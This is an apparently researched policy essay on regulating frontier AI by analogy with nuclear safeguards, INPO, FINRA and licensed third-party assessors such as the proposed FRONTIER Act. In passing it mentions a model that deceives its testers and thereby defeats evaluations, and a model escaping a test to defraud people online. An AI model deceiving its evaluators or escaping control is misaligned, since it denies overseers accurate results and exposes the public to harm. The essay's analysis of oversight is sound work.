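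The IAEA's director general reports to a board of 35 governments, which can declare a state in breach and refer it to the United Nations Security Council. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Inspectors had gathered the evidence, but governments with their own alliances decided what to do with it. The agency also cannot force a state to admit its inspectors. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

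### What inspectors could count in AI

In 2023 Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international body like the IAEA for superintelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that the IAEA is often proposed as a model but that the idea has many critics. They point to the agency's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, and the fact that governments share no experience of AI comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima. Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

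Models themselves are very hard to count because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place. The accounts would then have no gap like the one left by a theft of 8 kg of plutonium.

Chips are a better candidate because they are physical objects and a small number of companies make the most advanced ones. Hatz cites Baker, who argues that focusing on chips could make AI agreements about as verifiable as nuclear ones if governments prepare the methods early. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips in large data centres would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check the snapshots from a random sample of chips against those records.

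Sampling could work well. If a developer secretly used a tenth of its chips for a forbidden training run, a random sample of 50 chips would have only about a 0.5% chance of missing all of them. But that assumes inspectors know where every chip is and nobody has tampered with the snapshots. Chips are also harder to detect than plutonium because they emit no radiation.

Setting a threshold would be harder still. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little, whereas a computing threshold like the one in SB 53 goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Inspectors would have to keep lowering it, which would cover more and more ordinary businesses.

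An AI agency would also face harder politics. The United States and China, where the leading developers are, both have nuclear weapons, and the treaty does not subject them to full safeguards. The IAEA was mostly designed to stop other countries from catching up with the leading countries, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the leading countries themselves.

### An INPO for AI companies

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) examine nuclear power and aviation for lessons that could help bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. They think voluntary schemes can make good use of the companies' expertise. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* urges AI companies to start policing one another before they have an accident like Three Mile Island, and says the forum has "a very long way to go" to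 match INPO.

AI companies share the utilities' strongest motive, because the public would probably turn against the whole industry if one company's model helped an attacker black out a city. But a careless company would keep the profits from cutting corners and share the damage to the industry's reputation with its rivals. Even if every developer meant well, the one that most underestimated a risk would be likely to release its model first.

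Frontier AI companies compete far more directly than utilities did in 1979. Most utilities had a local monopoly, so one that lent an engineer to a neighbour lost no customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks watching Anthropic train a model would learn very valuable trade secrets. Competition law could also make it risky for rivals to agree on when to release models. INPO survived when many reactors began selling power in competitive markets in the late 1990s, so competition does not necessarily prevent this kind of inspection. But by then INPO was two decades old and the insurer already required membership.

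INPO has struggled to recruit new reactor companies, which is a more worrying sign. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit. Many of these companies have never run a reactor, so they have not seen how INPO's advice saves money, and some want to protect their designs. Young AI companies would probably have similar objections.

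Frontier developers also aren't required to insure against catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes requiring this insurance, perhaps through an insurer that the developers own jointly, so that each could vote on rules for the others. This might give an AI inspectorate the financial influence that NEIL gives INPO. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums, and the paper estimates that commercial insurance could cover at most about $20 billion. Liability insurance also did not prevent the meltdown at Three Mile Island, whose owner already had it.

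The third missing condition is a strong public regulator. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House safety plan that calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls. The commitments are only "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the plan needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. The same is true of the self-regulatory body, modelled on those in finance, described in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, a 2026 article in The Straits Times.

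Other industries have tried self-policing with less government backing. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the oil industry set up a safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobby group, which had spent years opposing mandatory safety-management rules. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, and an AI inspectorate should be equally separate from the companies' lobbyists.

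Some critics reject comparisons between AI and nuclear technology because nuclear weapons involve centralised control and clear physical limits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) answers that civilian power stations are the better comparison. This is fair, but the AI and nuclear power industries still differ in competition and regulation.

Other proposals start with government regulation. OpenAI's former safety lead wants AI regulated like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before a release (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for models, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. When the utilities founded INPO, the NRC could already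 close their reactors, and Peach Bottom's managers did not take INPO seriously until the NRC had closed theirs. AI companies could start a similar inspectorate now, but without a regulator behind it, a company with the worst rating, a 5, could carry on as before.

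## FINRA and the plan for an industry-funded AI standards body

American stockbrokers also regulate themselves, through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that inspects and disciplines brokerage firms. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning one with no federal supervisor.

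### How brokers regulate themselves

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, and in 1938 Congress extended this approach to brokers who traded elsewhere. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use". The SEC's role then grew, according to an August 2026 Cato Institute essay. In 1975, after gaps had appeared in the industry's self-policing, Congress let the SEC review more of the private bodies' rules and punishments and change the rules itself.

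The brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA. Firms that trade securities for the public have to join FINRA, which has no rival, and pay fees based mainly on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA keeps the fines it collects apart from its operating budget and restricts how it spends them (FINRA, 2026), which reduces the temptation to fine firms just to pay its own bills.

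FINRA's examiners visit firms regularly and can demand records and testimony. FINRA can fine a firm, expel it or ban an employee from the industry. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA also writes rules, but it has to file them with the SEC, which normally asks for public comments before it decides whether to approve them. For example, FINRA (2026) planned to file a June proposal on remote inspections with the SEC.

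FINRA's board has 16 to 25 members, and public governors, who come from outside the industry, outnumber industry governors. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, and each firm votes only for seats in its own size category, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026).

The public majority grew out of a scandal. In 1994 two economists reported that dealers on Nasdaq, a market the brokers' association then owned, hardly ever quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the association had policed the market poorly and that dealers had too much influence over its regulatory work. It ordered the association to give outsiders more seats.

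On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let it end the public majority on its board and have industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement Action* (2026). FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest disappeared when the association sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that the board would gain expertise. But FINRA's members still fund it and still want to avoid fines.

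Critics think FINRA is too soft. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, who said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

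### Two decades of visits to Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a respected brokerage and a Ponzi scheme in the same firm. The scheme, presented as an investment business, paid earlier investors with later investors' money. When he confessed in December 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

FINRA or its predecessor had examined the brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. The examiners looked at the firm's finances, internal controls, precautions against money laundering and emergency plans. From 1997 they also examined its trading every year. But the fraud was in the investment business, and FINRA had no general authority over investment advisers.

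In April 2009 FINRA's board ordered a review of these examinations and of those at firms linked to Allen Stanford, where brokers had sold certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. Charles Bowsher, a former head of the Government Accountability Office, chaired the four-member committee, and three of FINRA's industry governors advised it. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) urged FINRA to make fraud detection a central part of its examinations. According to Investment Executive's summary, it also told FINRA to end its "near-total reliance on data provided by member firms". *Statement From FINRA Chairman and CEO Richard G. Ketchum* acknowledged shortcomings.

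Stanford's fraud reflects worse on FINRA than Madoff's does, because FINRA's own members were selling Stanford's certificates and several people had warned FINRA that the certificates might be fraudulent. InvestmentNews' *Finra must review its exam process for broker-dealers* (2009) put the fraud at $7.2 billion. Although FINRA oversaw 4,895 firms at the time and could not investigate every tip at length, it missed a very large fraud.

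The SEC did no better. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had investigated them badly. A simple inquiry to the clearing house that records share ownership would have shown that Madoff did not hold the shares listed on his customers' statements. As at the Davis-Besse reactor, a second overseer added little protection because both relied on what the company told them. An AI overseer would need to run its own tests on the model that the company will release, because a developer's summary of its results is no more independent than Madoff's account statements were.

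### Alpine and the limits of private power

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a brokerage firm challenged FINRA's right to shut it down. FINRA had accused Alpine of misappropriating more than $54.5 million from customers, partly through excessive fees, according to Carlton Fields' *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*. FINRA ordered Alpine's expulsion in March 2022 and, while Alpine was appealing, began a faster case that could have expelled it at once. Alpine argued that Congress could not give a private body so much power.

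On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Under the private non-delegation doctrine, a private body may help enforce federal law only if a government agency has the final say. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the judges treated expulsion differently from other penalties because an expelled firm has to close its securities business, and the SEC cannot undo that by ruling in the firm's favor later.

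The decision was narrow. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) notes that the majority did not decide whether the Constitution's rules for appointing federal officers apply to FINRA. One judge, Justin Walker, would have gone further, objecting that the SEC "does not control FINRA's investigations, its prosecutions, or its initial adjudications" (quoted in Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*).

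The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts and held that it is a private body under sufficient SEC oversight, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reported that Alpine planned another appeal. For now FINRA can operate much as before, provided the SEC reviews an expulsion before it takes effect.

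A private AI regulator that could keep a model off the market would face the same challenge. The law professor Kevin Frazier wrote a paper on the problem in August, and its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The Cato essay argues that the legal remedy could defeat the purpose of self-regulation, since each added approval and appeal brings back the delays that a private body is supposed to avoid.

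The essay therefore proposes several small private evaluators, each overseen by an agency that knows the hazard. An evaluator for hacking might report to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. A public agency could block a release or punish a company, but an evaluator could do so only if an agency promptly reviewed its decision before it took effect.

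Leaving coercive powers with the government would probably satisfy the courts. Dividing the work by hazard is less convincing, because a model that deceives its testers could make every evaluator's results unreliable, and no existing agency specialises in deception by machines. The essay would put the Commerce Department's AI testing centre in charge of common thresholds and minimum tests, and the centre would need to cover deception too.

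### What Hassabis proposed

The proposal came after the administration used export controls against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026. Anthropic took them offline and spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

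He published his plan on 14 July. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calls for a standards body under federal oversight, with FINRA as the model. It would work as follows:

- The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier. It would update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first.
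- Developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
- Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This would apply to foreign models and to open ones, whose weights anyone can download.
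- Most of the money would come from the industry, to pay for scarce experts and large amounts of computing.
- If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

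Unlike SB 53's computing threshold, test scores would identify a dangerous model that was cheap to train, but developers could not tell in advance whether the rules applied to them. The plan also ties the review to a model's release, so a company could use a powerful model in its own research for months before the body saw it. Some of the most serious risks come from internal use.

Thirty days would be much better than the few that evaluators often get now, but the workload would be heavy. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks that autumn. If all four had needed the full 30 days, the body would have been reviewing two or three of them at a time, along with other companies' models.

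The plan won support from people who seldom agree. Kahn reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred it to direct government regulation. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power from the start to block a release, while Altman favoured an international forum that would certify countries and companies.

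### From a Treasury proposal to a private authority

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of the story, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan and Trump had not yet seen it. On the record, a White House official said only that the administration was considering several proposals. It was not clear who would fund the regulator, or what the SEC, which regulates securities, would do about AI.

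In the following weeks, officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Two people who had seen a draft described it to The Information (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). The order had stalled by the end of August.

On 15 September OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body modelled on FINRA. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. These details came from unnamed people, and Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that her outlet had not verified them. The companies had announced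 no launch by early December.

According to 李's summary of the report for a Chinese news site, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. 李 writes that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

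The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and certify independent auditors. The planners had not settled whether it would test models itself or leave that to the government's testing centre, which some of them thought had too few resources. They had discussed well-known people for the top posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and President Biden's former science adviser Arati Prabhakar, though nobody had yet formally approached some of them.

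### The companies' money and the credit raters

An AI standards body would depend on the companies whose products it judged. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this to banks paying credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that bundled mortgages into bonds chose and paid the agency that rated the bonds' safety. If one agency was strict, the bank could take its next bonds to another. According to the official inquiry into the crisis, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

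FINRA's funding is safer than this in one respect, because a broker cannot withhold its fees after a bad examination or take them to a more lenient rival. No single firm therefore has much financial influence over an examiner, but the industry as a whole still does, especially if it controls the board. The Council's analysis also warns of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire their own conflicts of interest.

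A voluntary AI standards body would be closer to a credit rating agency than to FINRA. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied most of its budget, any of the three could threaten to leave after a bad report. Requiring companies by law to pay, or collecting several years' funding in advance, would remove much of that threat.

The Council's analysis proposes dividing the money by purpose. Only neutral sources outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested", while AI companies could help fund shared testing equipment. This is a good division because writing standards costs less than running large tests, so a government or a group of foundations could afford it. Foundations have their own views, though, so their grants should be public.

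### Rivals and antitrust law

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, The Straits Times reported. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (2026), Graham Steele also worries that regulation could lock in a few incumbents at the public's expense. Steele was an assistant Treasury secretary under Biden and is now at the Roosevelt Institute, a left-leaning think tank.

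Hassabis partly answers this by exempting every model below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups and universities, and by offering open-source developers a place on the board. But the body would decide where the frontier began. If it set the thresholds high, it would miss dangerous models, but low thresholds would make young companies pay for the kind of lawyers and security staff that Google already employs.

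Open models are a harder case because a developer can repair a closed model after release but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Stricter checks before release are therefore reasonable for open models with dangerous abilities, even though the developers of closed models would benefit from those checks. Under the reported plan for the Standards Authority, however, Meta and many open-source developers would fall outside the first round of assessments. They would avoid the cost of being assessed, but their rivals would write the standards that might later apply to them.

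Antitrust law forbids competitors to make many agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new models could be one. Stock exchanges have faced this problem too. In 1963 the Supreme Court let Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer, sue the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut their direct telephone lines to his firms without telling him why. Antitrust law applied because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC did have authority over those.

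A federal supervisor could thus give AI companies some legal protection for a coordinated slowdown, particularly if Congress wrote that protection into law. A private authority could still publish testing methods with little legal risk, since industries often set technical standards together. It would face much more risk if it told its members when to release products. But government approval does not make an agreement good for customers. Stockbrokers had charged their customers fixed commissions since the eighteenth century, and commissions on large trades fell quickly once the SEC ended the practice.

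### Secrets, foreign governments and weak tests

FINRA's findings are mostly about money, and it publishes brokers' disciplinary records in a free database. An AI body might discover ways to make a model design a pathogen or break into a power grid. It would also have early access to every leading developer's models, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, according to the Council's analysis. Two of the three people who wrote the analysis had held senior AI posts in government, one of them at the National Security Agency.

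Under Hassabis's plan, federal agencies and the national laboratories would take part in tests that bear on national security. They know how to keep secrets, but too much classification would leave the public unable to judge whether the standards body was doing its job. The body should not keep its results secret, as INPO does with its grades for nuclear plants. It could publish whether a model passed, what kinds of danger the tests covered and how long they took, and withhold the instructions that made an attack work.

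Foreign governments may not accept an American body funded by American companies, and the Council's analysis predicts reluctance in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo. Access to the American market would give the standards some influence abroad, and Kahn points out that many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's judgements about medicines. But that agency belongs to a government, not to the drug companies. A rule about the American market would also have no effect on a model that another country built for its own army.

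The public may object that the tests cover only what companies and security agencies fear, and ignore jobs and privacy. A body of technical experts should probably leave most such questions to elected legislators. It would then need to state plainly on its certificates that a model had passed certain tests for catastrophic misuse, without claiming that the model was good for society.

Even a well-funded and honest body would have to rely on immature tests. According to the Council's analysis, there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Models soon reach the top scores on a benchmark, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the system. Hassabis proposes frequent updates and, eventually, secret tests that developers cannot train their models to pass. These measures would help, but testers still would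 not know what a model might do with better software around it or a month to work on a problem.

Weak tests are a good reason to start with voluntary reviews, because a false alarm in a compulsory test could cost a company billions of dollars, but they don't justify keeping reviews voluntary indefinitely. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio made the same point to Kahn's readers when he called for "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory review, with independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

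### FINRA without the SEC

Some people think the government should stay out. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies need independent standards and audits, and that a regulator under White House control would be worse. The improvised restrictions of June 2026 give this argument some support. A private authority could also start sooner than a government agency, and its certificates might matter commercially if large customers or insurers refused to deal with companies that lacked them.

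But the brokers' system depends heavily on the SEC. Most of the leading AI developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which Lawfare says lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The Standards Authority, as reported, would also lack all three. Its planners had not set out enforcement powers. A developer that failed a test could presumably release the model anyway or resign from the authority, whereas a broker that resigns from FINRA to escape a penalty gives up most of its business.

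AI companies would also lack the appeals available to FINRA members. Alpine could ask the SEC and the courts to review its expulsion because it was losing a legal right to trade, but a start-up that failed to win a private certificate might have no remedy except an antitrust suit. The Standards Authority would avoid most of FINRA's constitutional problems, but only because it would have so little power over anyone.

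Voters would have no way to influence a private AI standards body, whose founders could rewrite its constitution at a closed meeting. FINRA, by contrast, had to ask the SEC before giving the industry a majority on its board. The request became public, and anyone could object to it. Members of Congress can question the SEC's commissioners about their decision and change the law if they dislike it.

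The Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes Steele as saying that self-regulation "can be a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but cannot replace one. The Standards Authority could become a small part of such a framework. Congress could require developers to join it, have an agency oversee it and let that agency adopt its best standards, much as Medicare adopted a private fire code for hospitals. Hassabis's plan included federal oversight from the start and mandatory tests later. In the version the three companies are reportedly building, both would depend on a later government decision.

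## Private assessors under government supervision

Several plans for AI would create a market in third-party assessment, meaning testing or auditing by someone other than the developer. The government would license private assessors, and in most of the plans developers would choose among them, whereas brokers have to accept FINRA's examiners. Such a market could attract experts whom a federal agency cannot afford, but it could also reward the assessors who find the fewest problems.

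### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. In their scheme, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Every company in the industry must buy regulation from one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and switch later. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

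Competition would give the private regulators a reason to invent cheaper and better tests, and fees from the industry would let them match its salaries. The government would not have to rewrite its rules each time the technology changed, which would ease the pacing problem.

Hadfield and Clark recognised that companies might shop for a lenient regulator, so they relied on the government to measure outcomes. That is feasible for car crashes, which happen every day, but much harder for catastrophes. Suppose strict assessors keep each developer's risk of causing a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, and lenient ones let it rise to 1%. With five developers over ten years, the chance of no catastrophe is 95% under the strict assessors and still 61% under the lenient ones. The government would therefore learn little from a decade without a catastrophe about which assessors deserved their licences. It would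 have to judge their methods instead, which would require much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed assessors. A developer could submit to oversight by one of several government-authorised private bodies and, in return, gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over customers' misuse of its models. It would remain liable for its own accidents, for example if a model escaped from a test and defrauded people online. The private bodies would certify whole companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly.

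Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and AI has so many uses that a court could treat almost any crime as foreseeable. Lawsuits are also an inefficient way to set safety standards. Most cases settle or fail before trial, so they leave no precedent, and only about half of the money awarded reaches victims. These are real weaknesses, but the comparison with telephones is imperfect. A phone company cannot easily stop a fraudster from making a call, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help build a weapon. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers another reason to do so.

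The legal protection would attract only developers that expected to lose lawsuits without it. If courts proved reluctant to blame developers for misuse, a careless company could stay outside the scheme with little legal risk. In October 2026, however, a House Democrat floated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

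Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed a similar bargain in a 2025 bill, SB 813. The state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the senate's appropriations committee that May. SB 53, which California enacted that September, requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but not to hire an outside assessor. The Illinois legislature went further in 2026 and passed SB 315, whose main new feature was a requirement for independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

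### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It grew out of the frontier-model part of their June draft.

The bill has two levels of outside scrutiny. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether those plans are good enough. Probably fewer than ten American companies would count as very large.

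A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the assessors. Each applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests for approval. The department would have to revoke an assessor's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the second case, the assessor could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

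Assessments would take place at least every six months and would cover models that developers use only internally. Each would follow a timetable:

- The assessor sends its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before the government sees it.
- Within 14 days, the developer tells the assessor what it will do about any problems.
- Within another seven days, the assessor gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
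- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department its response, including that opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the assessor later learns something that invalidates its findings, it has seven days to file a new report. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

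In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law, so that tests can change as models do. Fathom likes the combination of competing assessors and revocable licences. Both arguments are reasonable. The assessors would also have the right to see unredacted records and internal systems, a large improvement on what outsiders can demand now.

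The bill does less to make developers follow an assessor's advice. A developer could pay up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an assessor, withholding records or failing to answer a report. But the bill sets no penalty for answering the report and rejecting its advice, although the department could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. A developer could apparently release a model that its assessor considered unsafe and accept the bad publicity, unless the danger was imminent.

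The standard is also vague. A developer passes if a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". An assessor applying that test literally would have to decide how much medical progress or economic growth justifies a given chance of a mass-casualty attack. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make that kind of choice and private regulators to carry it out. Congress or the Commerce Department should set a limit, even an approximate one, on the risk itself.

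Anyone suing a licensed assessor over a catastrophe would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, because one claim over a billion-dollar disaster would bankrupt a small assessor, and few would enter the business at that risk. But this standard would leave loss of the licence as the main legal penalty for careless work.

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the department could raise that threshold but not lower it. Ball estimates that training efficiency improves by around 400% a year, so a threshold that can only rise could soon miss dangerous models.

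Much would depend on the new under secretary, who would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The bill creates the under secretary's office in a single line among its definitions, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. This is a serious gap, since Congress learned of the safety warning about the Michigan reactor from an insider.

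### Other federal plans

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes that large developers hire an auditor every year, as in the FRONTIER Act, and that those with the most capable models also undergo periodic technical assessments. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre would certify the technical assessors and could give them grants. It would also test the most capable models before release, but could not block their release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

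That last rule protects companies from an agency that never finishes its work. It would also make the review a formality if Congress underfunded the centre, and nothing in the plan would stop companies from lobbying for a small budget. However, OpenAI rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability, so it asks for less legal protection than Ball would give it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan's audits and evaluations rely on methods that do not yet exist.

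In September OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for outside audits. This was the first time it had backed a federal mandate of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Companies may have good reasons to want audits, but they may also prefer auditors to a regulator because they can choose their auditors.

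Other plans give the government more direct control. Legisletter's *AI regulation* notes that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill would have federal evaluators review risk assessments through a programme in the Energy Department. Developers could not release an advanced system without complying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could also stop training, but only once a catastrophe was imminent.

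Another bill may follow. In November, three House members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

### Auditors in Gujarat

Under Ball's plan, the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's plan, the developer chooses and pays its assessor. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

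In Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit an outside audit every year, from auditors they chose and paid themselves. Starting in 2009, researchers and the state's pollution regulator tested a different system at 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit. Engineers measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of plants soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, auditors earned more for more accurate readings.

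Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements found that 59% did. The auditors had reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their competence or character.

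Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. This evidence is unusually good because few studies of auditing can show that better reports led to less harm. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

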